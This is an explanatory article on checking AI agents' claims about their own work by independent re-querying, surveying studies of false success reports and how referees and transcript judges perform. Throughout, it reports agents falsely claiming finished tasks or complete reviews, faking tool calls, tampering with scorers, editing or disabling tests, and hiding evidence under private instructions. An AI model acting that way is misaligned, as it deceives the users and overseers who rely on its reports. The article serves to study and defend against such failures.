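# Checking an AI agent's claims by independent re-querying

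## What does it mean for a referee to re-query an agent's claim?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and then reports what it did. The report can be false, and the people who assigned the task often see little else. In independent re-querying, a separate process called the referee checks for false reports. It runs its own queries on the system that the agent changed, or on another source of evidence, and compares the results with the agent's report.

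An airline agent tells a customer that it has updated her reservation and refunded $686 to her card, but the airline's database has no record of the refund. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses this case to illustrate false success, a run in which the agent says it has finished the task but the state of the system shows that it has not.

Three checkers could review this run. The one that does the least work accepts the agent's closing message and records a refund of $686 without checking further.

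Another method gives the full record of the conversation to a second model and asks whether the agent did what the customer wanted. That model can only find problems that show in the record. If the agent never called the refund tool, or called it and got an error, a careful reader could notice. Even so, the models that Advani tested mostly relied on the confident closing message and accepted the claim. If the tool returned "success" and the payment system then dropped the request, the record would look just like that of a real refund, so the second model couldn't detect the failure from the record alone.

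The last checker looks in the refunds table for a row with this reservation number, without consulting the conversation. It finds no such row and rejects the claim.

### Claims, transcripts and referees

A claim is a statement by the agent that can be true or false. The airline agent's message contains at least two, one about the reservation and one about the refund. The refund claim has three parts: a refund exists, it was for $686, and it went to this customer's card. A referee needs a question for each part, because a row for $68.60 would confirm that some refund exists but refute the amount.

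An agent's self-report is its own account of what it did or achieved. The transcript is the record of the run: the messages, the tool calls (requests that the agent sends to other software) and whatever the tools returned. A transcript judge is a model that reads the transcript and decides whether the agent succeeded, without gathering anything new. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, also distinguishes the transcript, which may end with "Your flight has been booked", from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database.

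Unlike a transcript judge, a referee gathers its own evidence before giving a verdict. Each new query it runs is a re-query. A referee can be a single database query or something more elaborate. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), for instance, uses six model roles to extract the claims from a finished run, turn them into checks, run those checks and review the evidence. The system keeps that evidence with the verdict so that anyone who doubts the decision can replay it.

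Whether an agent succeeded and whether its report is true are separate questions, because an agent can fail and say so, or do the work and misdescribe it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that correctly created four new to-do files but then reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the directory held 10. A check on the files alone would have passed this run and missed the wrong count in the report.

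A false claim is also not necessarily a lie. None of the checks so far shows what the agent "knew" when it wrote its message, and a referee can do its job without determining that.

### Where a referee can put its questions

The most direct target is the state of the system, as with the refunds table. This suits claims about what exists now or what the agent changed, such as a payment, a calendar entry or a saved file. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a referee for agents that operate phones and computers. In one case from the paper, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported that it had finished. Two simpler checkers passed the run, while VeriCUA read the phone's media store and rejected it. To check a claim about a change, a referee also needs to know the earlier state, because a refund from last month would satisfy a referee that checked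 only whether the customer has a refund. VeriCUA therefore records the relevant storage on its Android test phones before the agent starts and compares it with the later state.

Some things that matter about a run can't be checked by querying state, such as whether the agent explained the fare rules clearly. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) uses the shop's catalogue, the tool log and a reconstruction of the customer's cart to determine what the agent retrieved and changed. It uses a model judge only for questions of meaning or quality that those records leave open.

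Other claims rest on a source. Suppose the airline agent had said that clause 4 of the fare rules entitles the customer to a full refund. The referee would have to read clause 4, because the refunds table can't confirm what it says. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), every claim comes with a locator, an address for the passage or value that should support it, and the verifier fetches the content from the original source. If the claim is exact, such as that a household budget has a stored savings goal of $20,000, a program compares the claimed value with the fetched one. If the claim takes interpretation, a separate model call checks it using only the claim and the fetched passage. This kind of re-query can test whether the source exists and supports the claim, but not whether the source is right.

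A referee can also run the work again. This fits claims such as "all tests pass" or "the script gives 0.83", where the thing at issue is the result of a procedure that somebody else can repeat. There is more than one way to do it:

- Re-run the check on the saved output. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, take runs that a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) has already scored, and apply the benchmark's own grading program to the output again. They compare the agent's claim of success with this new grade. The old score would be a worse yardstick, since a zero might come from a grading error and make an honest agent look dishonest.
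- Replay the agent's actions. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) starts a fresh copy of the task environment, repeats the recorded commands up to the point where the agent had a candidate solution, and then calls the official evaluator.
- Give the agent the whole task again. Sediqin and colleagues do this five times per task. It tests a different claim, namely that the agent can do the task reliably. An agent that passes one time in five may have told the plain truth about the time it passed.

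In the airline case, the referee could recompute the $686 from the fare and the cancellation fee. It should not re-run the refund on the live system, because that would issue a second payment. The referee can safely replay work only in a copy of the environment, or when the work has no outside effects.

The remaining target is the agent itself, asked again in a fresh session, a new conversation that contains nothing from the old one. In that session, the model has no information about whether it issued the refund. If it has access to the database, it can look, but then the re-query checks the state of the system and the model only runs the query. A fresh session can, however, test a claim that rests on the model's own knowledge or reasoning, for example that a cancellation under these fare rules yields $686. If one session arrives at $686 and another at $412 from the same facts, at least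 one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model that misreads the rules may misread them the same way every time.

### False acceptance and false alarm

A referee can itself be wrong, in two ways that have very different costs.

| | The claim is true: the refund exists | The claim is false: there is no refund |
|---|---|---|
| **Referee accepts** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance: the customer waits for money that is not coming |
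| **Referee rejects** | False alarm: staff investigate a refund that went through, and may pay it twice | Correct rejection |

Some referees can also abstain, with a verdict of "could not be checked". If the refunds database is down, an empty answer is not evidence that the refund is missing. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checking programs for agent tasks, allows pass, fail or no verdict, and VeriCUA can abstain as well. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* instead rejects an agent's claim to have emailed a report because the verifier cannot retrieve the source cited for the claim, although the email may still have been sent. When Sun and colleagues score VeriCUA against benchmark labels, they count its abstentions as "fail", so a successful run on which it abstains counts as a false alarm.

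Papers differ in which verdict they count as positive, so "false positive" can refer to opposite errors. For Sun and colleagues, success is the positive class, so a false positive is a failed run that the referee accepted. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI-assisted work in economic theory, a verifier's false positive is a spurious objection, and the dangerous error is a false negative, a flaw that the verifier misses. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) likewise uses the heading "False positives" for runs with false alarms. Most of these alarms arose because the user had approved a recipient in free text, which the system's list of permitted recipients did not use.

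The same referee can have very different false-positive rates depending on whether success or error is the positive class. In a batch of 100 refund claims, suppose 10 are false, so the base rate, the share of claims that are false before any check, is 10%. The referee accepts 2 of the 10 false claims and rejects 3 of the 90 true ones. Its false-positive rate is 2 out of 10, or 20%, if success is the positive class, but 3 out of 90, or about 3%, if error is.

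Precision, the share of the referee's verdicts of one kind that are right, has the same problem. This referee accepts 89 claims and is right about 87 of them, so its precision for "accept" is about 98%. It rejects 11 and is right about 8, so its precision for "reject" is about 73%. If the verdict isn't specified, "98% precision" could therefore describe a referee that is wrong in more than a quarter of its rejections.

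Both columns of the table also depend on how one defines a false claim, and that definition can change the results considerably. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for fabricated references. Four of its fourteen types of bad reference involve works that exist. The benchmark normally counts a flag on these four types as a correct detection. Counting it as a false accusation instead changed the rank of 16 of the 20 tool configurations and put a different one first.

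Whether a claim is accepted also depends on the standard of proof. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent's claim that `npm install`, a command that installs software packages, had generated the file package-lock.json. The transcript showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded. Their human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. Their automated detector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards, and this counted as a false alarm. The detector reads only the transcript, whereas a referee with access to the folder could have checked for the file by listing the folder's contents, provided that nobody had deleted it in the meantime.

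### What "independent" would require

Almost every system of this kind calls its check independent, but the word has several meanings. At a minimum, the referee must make its own observations rather than reread the agent's. VeriCUA builds this into its rules by labeling the agent's completion message "asserted" evidence and a file read or database query "attested" evidence. Asserted evidence may suggest where to look, but it cannot establish on its own that the agent met a requirement. The software that executes the reads assigns the labels, so the model doing the checking cannot relabel a claim as an observation.

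Separate judgement is harder to get. It depends partly on keeping the agent's account from the referee. In *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), the final check receives the task instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) similarly gives the verifier none of the agent's reasoning or prompts. *Veritas* goes further in one respect, writing its checking program before any attempt at the task, so no agent's account can influence it.

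But a referee that has never seen the agent's reasoning may still reason like the agent. In VeriCUA's tests on live systems, the agent and the referee ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. The referee gathered its own evidence, but a model that misunderstands an instruction while doing the task could misunderstand it again while checking.

The last requirement is that the referee use a channel the agent cannot write to. Suppose the airline agent adds a note to the customer's file, "refund of $686 issued", and the referee reads the file. The referee has freshly observed the live system, but it has only found the agent's self-report in another place. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns more generally that an agent can alter the object under evaluation or select evidence that makes a wrong action look successful. StateAct's check guards against one version of this by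 rejecting evidence found only in side files the agent created. In one run, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar, but the calendar held only 8, although a copy in the Downloads folder was complete.

The referee needs a record that the agent can change only by doing what it claims to have done. Requiring that the agent be unable to change the record at all would be too strict, since an agent that issues refunds must be able to add rows to the refunds table. If a row appears only when the payment system has accepted the refund, the row is good evidence. If the agent can insert the row directly, the row is no better evidence than the agent's note.

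## How often are agents' reports of their own work wrong?

Independent checking takes time and computing power, so its value depends partly on how often agents' reports are wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this for one kind of claim, that the agent had reviewed everything the user asked it to. Their tasks were long but feasible, with nothing broken, whereas earlier comparisons, including Advani's, mostly concerned tasks that had failed or that experimenters had deliberately obstructed.

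### Reviews that left files unread

The OverclaimBench test suite has five tasks. In two, the agent works through documents to plan a software team's next block of work or to vet 240 mathematical proofs. The other three involve code: a security audit, a review of cloud infrastructure settings and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. Each task has between 100 and 519 files, with one to four planted defects. The files for each task fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model tested, so lack of room doesn't explain why those models left files unread. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs.

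A program counted a file as opened if the tool outputs contained at least one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient measure, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A model judge then compared the reports from those runs with the list of unread files. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it claims a full review or doesn't mention the unread files, and 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading.

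Some of the claims are plainly false. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 "in full". Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", after opening 175 of them. It missed a defect in one of the other 46. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the same code, which was true, but it had not read 85 of them.

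A referee that checked each claim in GPT-5.6-terra's report separately could pass them all. To catch the omission, it would have to start from the task and check whether the agent opened every file it was supposed to review. Like this one, about a third of the misleading reports (213 of 622) make no explicit false claim of full coverage.

| What happened in the run | Runs | Planted defects missed |
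|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Agent left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Agent left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Agent left files unread and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file, mainly because agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and 1.8% of the rest. Agents that admitted gaps missed the most defects (76.8%), so admitting gaps is not a sign of thorough work, although it does give the user a reason to look further. Part of that 76.8% probably comes from the proof task, where admissions were more common and the defects were harder to spot. The 1.8 ratio also pools easy and hard tasks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of overclaiming.

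I would not carry these rates over to agents' work in general.

 

Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably elicit the behavior, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports also varied by model, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The judge is a smaller concern, since it gave the same answer all eight times it classified the run for 91.1% of incomplete runs. It could still be consistently wrong, but the count of unread files doesn't depend on it.

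As evidence from everyday use, Smyth and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues' analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of misalignment episodes. This is a share of misalignment episodes, not of all reports, so it doesn't measure how often reports are false.

### Why a fixed discount does not work

The share of success claims that are false can differ widely between agents, so a user can't reliably correct for them by applying the same discount to every agent. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on the same 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work. The stronger agent, built on the model qwen3.7-plus, claimed success in 331 runs and was right in 267 of them (80.7%). The weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, was right in 44.9% of the runs where it claimed success. Applying the stronger agent's discount to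 the weaker agent's claims would give about 1.8 times the weaker agent's actual number of successes.

The 80.7% also looks less impressive given that the stronger agent succeeded in 80.3% of its runs. The agent claimed success after 92% of its successes and 90% of its failures, so the user could learn almost nothing from the claim. Of its 71 failed runs, 64 ended in a success claim, six ran out of steps and a content filter stopped one. The agent never declared failure, although it had a command for doing so.

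The weaker agent completed 32.1% of the tasks, and 44.9% of its success claims were true. It must therefore have been about 1.7 times as likely to claim success after a success as after a failure, and at least two-fifths of its failed runs must have ended without a success claim. Kumar and colleagues see the same qualitative pattern in both agents, but by this ratio the weaker agent's claims were more informative than the stronger agent's, even though they were false more often.

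A little algebra shows why no constant can work. Let *s* be the share of tasks that the agent completes, *a* the chance that it claims success after completing one, and *b* the chance that it claims success after failing. Then

share of success claims that are true = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

With the stronger agent's values, *a* = 0.92 and *b* = 0.90, about 80% of its claims are true when it completes 80% of its tasks. On harder work, the share falls to 51% if it completes half the tasks and to 30% if it completes 30%. Its messages could read the same in all three cases. To adjust the discount, the user would need to know the completion rate on the new tasks, which the reports were supposed to provide.

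Small changes in the instructions can also change the rate. Smyth and colleagues tested six of their models again in 1,200 runs, either requiring or forbidding subagents (helper agents that do part of the main agent's work). Requiring subagents cut explicit false claims of full coverage from 34.5% of all runs to 16.3%, mostly because more reviews were complete. Among incomplete reviews, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

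Even correctly discounting an agent's reports for its error rate gives only the total number that are true. An airline that knows 20 of its 100 refund messages are false still doesn't know which customers to pay.

An agent's stated confidence might help identify doubtful claims. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (Pan, Zhou and Hu, 2026) tested such confidence in Contexto, a word game that ranks each guess by how close its meaning is to that of a hidden target word. Language models proposed guesses in an evolutionary search, a loop that keeps the best guesses and asks the model for variations on them. With its proposals, the model stated the chance of reaching the top 100. The study collected 12,249 of these self-reports.

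All three models were far too confident. Qwen-3 14B put its chance of success at 47.7% on average but succeeded 10.0% of the time, an overstatement by a factor of 4.8. The factor was 6.1 for Gemma-4 12B and 9.3 for Ministral-3 14B. The probabilities were still of some use, since Gemma in particular tended to give higher ones to its better guesses. However, Gemma's probabilities were also the furthest from the observed frequencies.

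Reports that accompanied guesses the search kept were not detectably more accurate than those that accompanied guesses it discarded. This is unsurprising, because selection rewarded only the rank of the guess. The models' weights never changed, so the result provides little evidence about training. Pan and colleagues also replayed 754 steps with the model's earlier explanations removed or replaced with unrelated text or filler, and found no detectable effect on later guesses. These results come from one word game and three fairly small models. They also concern forecasts, and a wrong forecast is different from a false claim about finished work.

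### Does the agent's own checking solve the problem?

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* had ten agents attempt each of 89 command-line tasks three times, and the official grader scored the first complete solution in each run. After reaching that solution, the agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases, although the basic instructions didn't tell them to. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time.

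A passed check was much weaker evidence. The agents' checks exposed only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and a solution that passed was correct just 51.5% of the time. That figure is low largely because so many first solutions were wrong. On average, about 32 of every 100 first solutions were right, and 29 of those passed. About 26 of the 68 wrong ones also passed, so only roughly 29 of the 55 passing solutions were correct. GPT-5.5's checks caught a smaller share of its errors than those of the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B (49.6% against 69.8%), but its passing solutions were correct more often (64.2% against 29.8%) because far more of its first solutions were correct.

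Many of the checks may also have been too narrow. The study counted a check as a pass if it confirmed the property the agent chose to examine, so listing a folder and finding the expected file there counted as a pass, regardless of what the file contained.

Smyth and colleagues describe a different weakness. They asked a model to approve a single defective proof. In the runs where it did, the model restated the faulty step correctly, without flagging the change, and then found nothing wrong. It had apparently recognized a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given, though they offer this only as an interpretation.

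Agents repaired 49.4% of the errors that their checks exposed, from 23.7% for Qwen3.5-9B to 75.7% for GLM-5.2. Some of the unrepaired errors may have gone unnoticed, because the model judges that labeled the runs counted an error as exposed whenever the output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent overlooked it.

Still, the work that agents did after their first complete solution raised the share of correct solutions from 31.9% to 57.3%, so self-checking is worth having. The 51.5% figure describes the first round of checks, not the final reports. Training can improve self-checking further. Three smaller models that learned from a stronger model's demonstrations of checking and repair gained between 9.7 and 16.9 percentage points in task success. The best of them reached 63.3%, so more than a third of its attempts were still wrong.

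### When agents rely on each other

Adding more agents doesn't necessarily add more checking. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations, such as a buyer and a seller. Each agent had private files and tools. Across 488 scenarios, the researchers found no case of an agent re-fetching a document or re-querying a source to test another agent's factual claim, though some agents did re-run calculations.

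In one case, an agent said that it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have retrieved pages through the command line. The other agents accepted this and stopped trying. In another case, a lead agent filed a conclusion with the note "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four. It had relied on text that a colleague had quoted.

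Agents did not always act on contradictions they noticed. One shopping agent saw that a merchant's claim of an 18-day wait conflicted with a warehouse list showing units in stock, but it abandoned the purchase anyway. Agents checked claims when the protocol forced them to, for example through a program that compared two results and returned "FAIL".

The finding of zero re-checks needs some care because many of the documents sat in another agent's private container, so in some runs an agent presumably had no way to look. Automated tools also did much of the tagging, and Shekkizhar and colleagues acknowledge that the tools may have missed failures. The result also may not extend to subagents working for the same user. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Fable 5 used six subagents and reported that it had "personally re-verified" their most serious findings against the source code. That statement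 is also a self-report, and the benchmark's verdict on the run covered only which files the agents had opened.

### Do false reports show an intent to deceive?

A speaker lies only if they believe a statement is false and intend to mislead. Most of these studies measure only whether a report matches a record. OverclaimBench checks whether the agent's own tool outputs contradict its report, and its definition deliberately excludes intent. An agent whose context shows 46 unopened files had the information to report them, but that doesn't establish why it claimed otherwise.

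During one failed run, the stronger agent in Kumar and colleagues' study wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then marked the task as done without mentioning its doubts in its final report. Phrases that signal trouble or a change of approach appeared in 83% of its failed runs and 45% of its successful ones, although the failed runs were also 2.4 times as long. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception.

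Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could produce such reports without the model intending to deceive. Graders may have rewarded convincing summaries, so that admitting a gap lowered the model's score. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, so training never separated doing the work from claiming to have done it. They test neither explanation. OpenAI did trace false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, and it responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews, but it is unclear how much the training helped because there is no version without it for comparison.

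Sometimes intent is easier to infer. In several of Shekkizhar and colleagues' security scenarios, an agent received private instructions to hide which computer an attacker had used. It then received proof of the computer's identity but still reported a decoy. Without the instructions and logs, an outsider could not have distinguished this from an honest mistake.

Intent matters to a referee mainly because it affects how far the referee can trust the other records. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and experimented with tampering. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

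## What can be learned from reading the transcript, and what does it miss?

The transcript is the most convenient evidence about a run because it already exists when the agent finishes, and a second model can read it within seconds without access to the user's files or accounts. Reading it helps only if it contains something that distinguishes a successful run from a failed one, and sometimes it doesn't.

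### Two states, one transcript

Suppose a user asks an agent to change the delivery date in a contract from May 3 to May 13. The agent sends the edit to a text editor, the editor returns "1 replacement made", and the agent reports that the contract now has the new date. Normally the editor then saves the new text to disk, but in one run the disk is full, so the change exists only in the editor's memory and is lost when the session closes. A colleague who opens the contract the next day still sees May 3.

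As with the refund request that the payment system dropped, the transcripts of the normal run and the failed run are identical. A reader who gives the same text the same verdict will accept both runs or reject both, and so be wrong about one. Using a more capable model, a better prompt or a panel of five judges would not help, because the transcripts would still be identical.

Guessing doesn't help either. Let *q* be the share of runs with this transcript in which the edit never reached the disk. A reader who accepts with probability *p* is wrong at the rate

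*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

which cannot fall below the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. If the edit fails in 3 of 100 such runs, the best a reader can do is accept all 100. That reader is right 97% of the time and catches none of the failures.

A referee can tell the two runs apart by reading the file from disk. If the agent had reopened the saved file before reporting, the transcript would contain the old date. How much a transcript reveals about the system therefore depends on what the agent happened to look at.

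The argument sets a minimum error for transcript judges, but it doesn't show that they come close to it. Some failures are visible in the transcript, such as when the agent never called the refund tool. When a judge misses a failure, the evidence may have been absent from the transcript, or the judge may have overlooked it.

### How well do models judge transcripts?

Advani tested transcript judges on runs from two benchmarks. The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A program scores each run by comparing the final state with the one the task calls for. Advani collected 9,876 runs from eight model families, and 1,730 of those runs had failed.

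Advani sorted these failures by their closing messages. He counted a run as a false success if the message had a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and none such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". He counted it as an honest failure if the message had only the second kind of phrase, and as ambiguous if it had both kinds or neither. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs. In a sample of 200 runs from the first two groups, human labels matched Advani's 91.5% of the time.

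A longer transcript is not necessarily more informative. Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in its false successes it argued that the action should have worked and didn't check whether it had. False successes made up 79% of its failures, the highest share of any model tested. The lowest was 13%, for GPT-5.2.

In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents carry out tasks in simulated apps, such as email, payments and shopping. They record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the label doesn't depend on how they word a message. Advani used 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) the agent had recorded "success". The models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder) are from the 2024 generation, so this percentage is a poor guide to current agents.

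For tau2-bench, five models judged about 300 runs: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each said whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was in that answer. Advani tried five versions of the exercise:

- the full transcript
- the transcript without the agent's closing message
- only the user's requests, the tool calls and their results
- the full transcript with a checklist of things to verify
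- the full transcript with an instruction to go through it turn by turn

Three of the judges also tried the task with the official specification, which lists the actions that the agent should have taken.

Advani reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best combination of judge and prompt was Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, at 0.640, and the official specification did not improve on that (0.632).

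| | tau2-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Runs collected | 9,876 | 1,879 |
| Groups to tell apart | False successes and real successes | False successes and admitted failures |
| Best judge (AUROC) | 0.640 | 0.537 |
| Simple classifiers (AUROC) | 0.825 to 0.849 | 0.915 to 0.953 |

Confident wording accounts for some of the judges' errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated failure 0.27 to 0.36 less likely in transcripts with confident phrases than in transcripts with admissions, regardless of the real outcome. Those transcripts may have differed in other ways, but Advani also tested wording more directly by having GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of honest failures as confident announcements, without changing the tool calls. The rewording led GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, to change their verdicts in 11 of 45 cases each.

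On AppWorld, the judges saw a list of calls to the apps, such as a request to read a shopping cart, with no closing message. Advani concludes that the judges treated a long series of actions as a sign that the work was finished. However, the score of 0.54 is weak evidence that they missed failures, because every AppWorld run in the comparison had failed. A judge that correctly called them all incomplete would also score about 0.5, unless its confidence happened to differ between the groups. Of these results, only the one from tau2-bench is relevant to false success.

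### Was the evidence missing or overlooked?

Advani also trained simple classifiers to detect false success from counts of words and word pairs in the transcripts, with extra weight on the rarer ones. They scored 0.83 to 0.85 on tau2-bench tasks that were not in the training data. A small language model trained for the same job did no better, at 0.827.

The classifiers had no access to the database, so the signs they picked up must have been in the record. Missing information therefore can't explain all of the judges' poor performance.

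An obvious worry is that the classifiers had only relearned the phrases that Advani used for labeling. They did almost as well without the closing message, though: 0.924, against 0.934 with the closing message alone. (Both figures are higher than 0.85 because this test allowed the same tasks to appear in training.)

The classifiers may have benefited more from another shortcut, recognizing telecom runs. Only 15 of the 616 false successes came from telecom, compared with 3,608 of the 8,146 real successes. By these counts, a rule that trusted every telecom run and suspected every other run would score about 0.71. This can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier reached 0.834 on the judges' test set, which Advani balanced across domains. But when Advani trained classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the best averaged only about 0.69, apparently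 because it had learned signs of failure specific to the domain it was trained on. With 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, its score recovered to 0.83.

Advani also compares how many false successes each method finds when it flags the most suspicious 10% of runs for human review. The classifier found 72% and the best judge 13%, but these numbers aren't comparable because false successes were much more common in the judge's test. The published precision and recall imply that they made up about 45% of runs there and about 7% in the classifier's test. When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can find at most about 22% of them, so the judge's 13% is better than it looks. The classifier still has the advantage in AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

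Half of the runs that the classifier flagged were real successes. Advani therefore recommends using the classifier to choose which runs people review first, and checking the system directly when more is at stake.

The 0.95 on AppWorld has little practical value as a check, because it comes from distinguishing agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, which a user can already do by reading what the agent said. The patterns behind it are still informative. False claims tended to follow long series of read requests with no request that changed the state, while honest failures often contained repeated attempts to place an order. A judge could in principle notice when an agent claims a purchase but never sent an order.

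### When success is visible to someone else

In the telecom tasks of tau2-bench, the simulated customer can also check the state. False successes made up 3% of failures in those tasks, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks. One plausible reason is that the customer can tell the agent something it would not otherwise know, such as that the phone still has no signal.

Advani treats this as a hypothesis because there was only one such domain, with 15 false successes, and it differs from the others in more ways than who can check. The labeling may also contribute, because several of the phrases concern reservations, orders and refunds, which fit an airline or a shop better than a repair. But even if all the ambiguous telecom runs were false successes, the share would be only about 21%.

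*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) compared a task where a judge could see success with one where it couldn't. An agent repeatedly edited a website's sign-up pages, and after each edit an evaluator decided whether to keep the change.

In the first task, the agent edited a website to increase sign-ups. A simulator, hidden from the agent and the judge, calculated sign-ups from four features of the site, such as page size and the number of steps. The judge was a stronger model than the agent and read the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Over three runs, it accepted 9 edits, 4 of which had not increased sign-ups, and rejected 3 of the 8 edits that had increased them. Its reasons were often sensible. For example, it accepted a styled banner and a list of benefits because they seemed to make signing up easier, but they made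 the page heavier, which reduced sign-ups by 23.

The second task had five requirements that anyone could check on the site, including an email field, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. On this task the judge accepted only edits that made progress, so its error rate fell to 0.00. The error rate of the agent's self-assessment fell only from 0.56 to 0.50. Even though the requirements could be checked on the site, the agent called its edits improvements whether or not they were, so accepting its word meant accepting every edit.

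The experiment used only one agent model, one judge model and three runs per condition. The tasks also differ in more than visibility, since counting words is easier than predicting what visitors will do. An earlier version of the experiment gives a somewhat cleaner comparison. On the same five requirements, the judge's error rate was 0.17 when the system cut off part of its input, and zero when it had the full files, the changes and its earlier verdicts.

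Park and Choi also had an evaluator that read the simulator directly and never accepted a useless edit. This was true by definition, because the evaluator used the same measurement that determined which edits were useless. It did accept the removal of an email verification step, which the judge had rejected because it would only produce more unverified sign-ups. The judge's objection was reasonable, but the simulator measured only the number of sign-ups.

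### What the final state leaves out

Conversely, two runs can follow different paths to the same final state, and a referee that checks only that state must give both the same verdict. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may have fixed a bug by understanding the problem or by copying the fix from the project's version history. Two failed runs may also both score zero even though one agent made a typing error and the other deleted a whole branch of the code.

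CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, searched the transcripts of its own evaluations for such cases and published the results in December 2025. On one benchmark, the agent had to use a particular security flaw to disable a server. GPT-4o instead overwhelmed the server with random data, and the scoring program passed the run because the server had stopped responding. On another benchmark, made up of hacking exercises, GPT-5 and o3 sometimes found the answer in online write-ups. On a set of 498 programming tasks, o4-mini passed five by writing code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. In one of the five, it switched off the check that was failing.

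Some attempts to cheat leave no trace in the graded state. Several models edited the tests that would grade their code, but the edits had no effect because the scoring program restored the original tests before grading. Only the transcript shows that the models tried. The UK's AI Security Institute used a model to read full transcripts of its cyber evaluations and find rule-breaking. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the agents did not reliably admit breaking the rules when asked.

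A transcript can also show that an agent skipped a required step on the way to a correct result. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found that 27% to 78% of the recorded successes on an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark contained procedural violations, such as bypassing a policy check. A transcript can also show why a task remains unsolved. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* gives the example of a refusal scanner, a tool that looks for agents that declined a task. A score of zero doesn't distinguish these agents from ones that tried and failed.

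Reading transcripts sometimes reveals that the state check is wrong. When Kirgis and colleagues read runs from the airline part of that earlier benchmark, they found errors and ambiguities in the tasks. Because of these flaws, the benchmark had understated by nearly 50% how often agents could solve a task five times out of five. Advani's labels come from the benchmark's successor, so any such flaws that remain in it would affect the labels too.

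For claims about the agent's own conduct, such as "I checked every file", the transcript is often the main evidence, which is why OverclaimBench uses it. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) automates this kind of check. A person first approves a list of the places the agent must search, the documents it may use and the cutoff date for those documents. A program then compares the list with the log of the agent's searches and downloads, without using a model as a judge.

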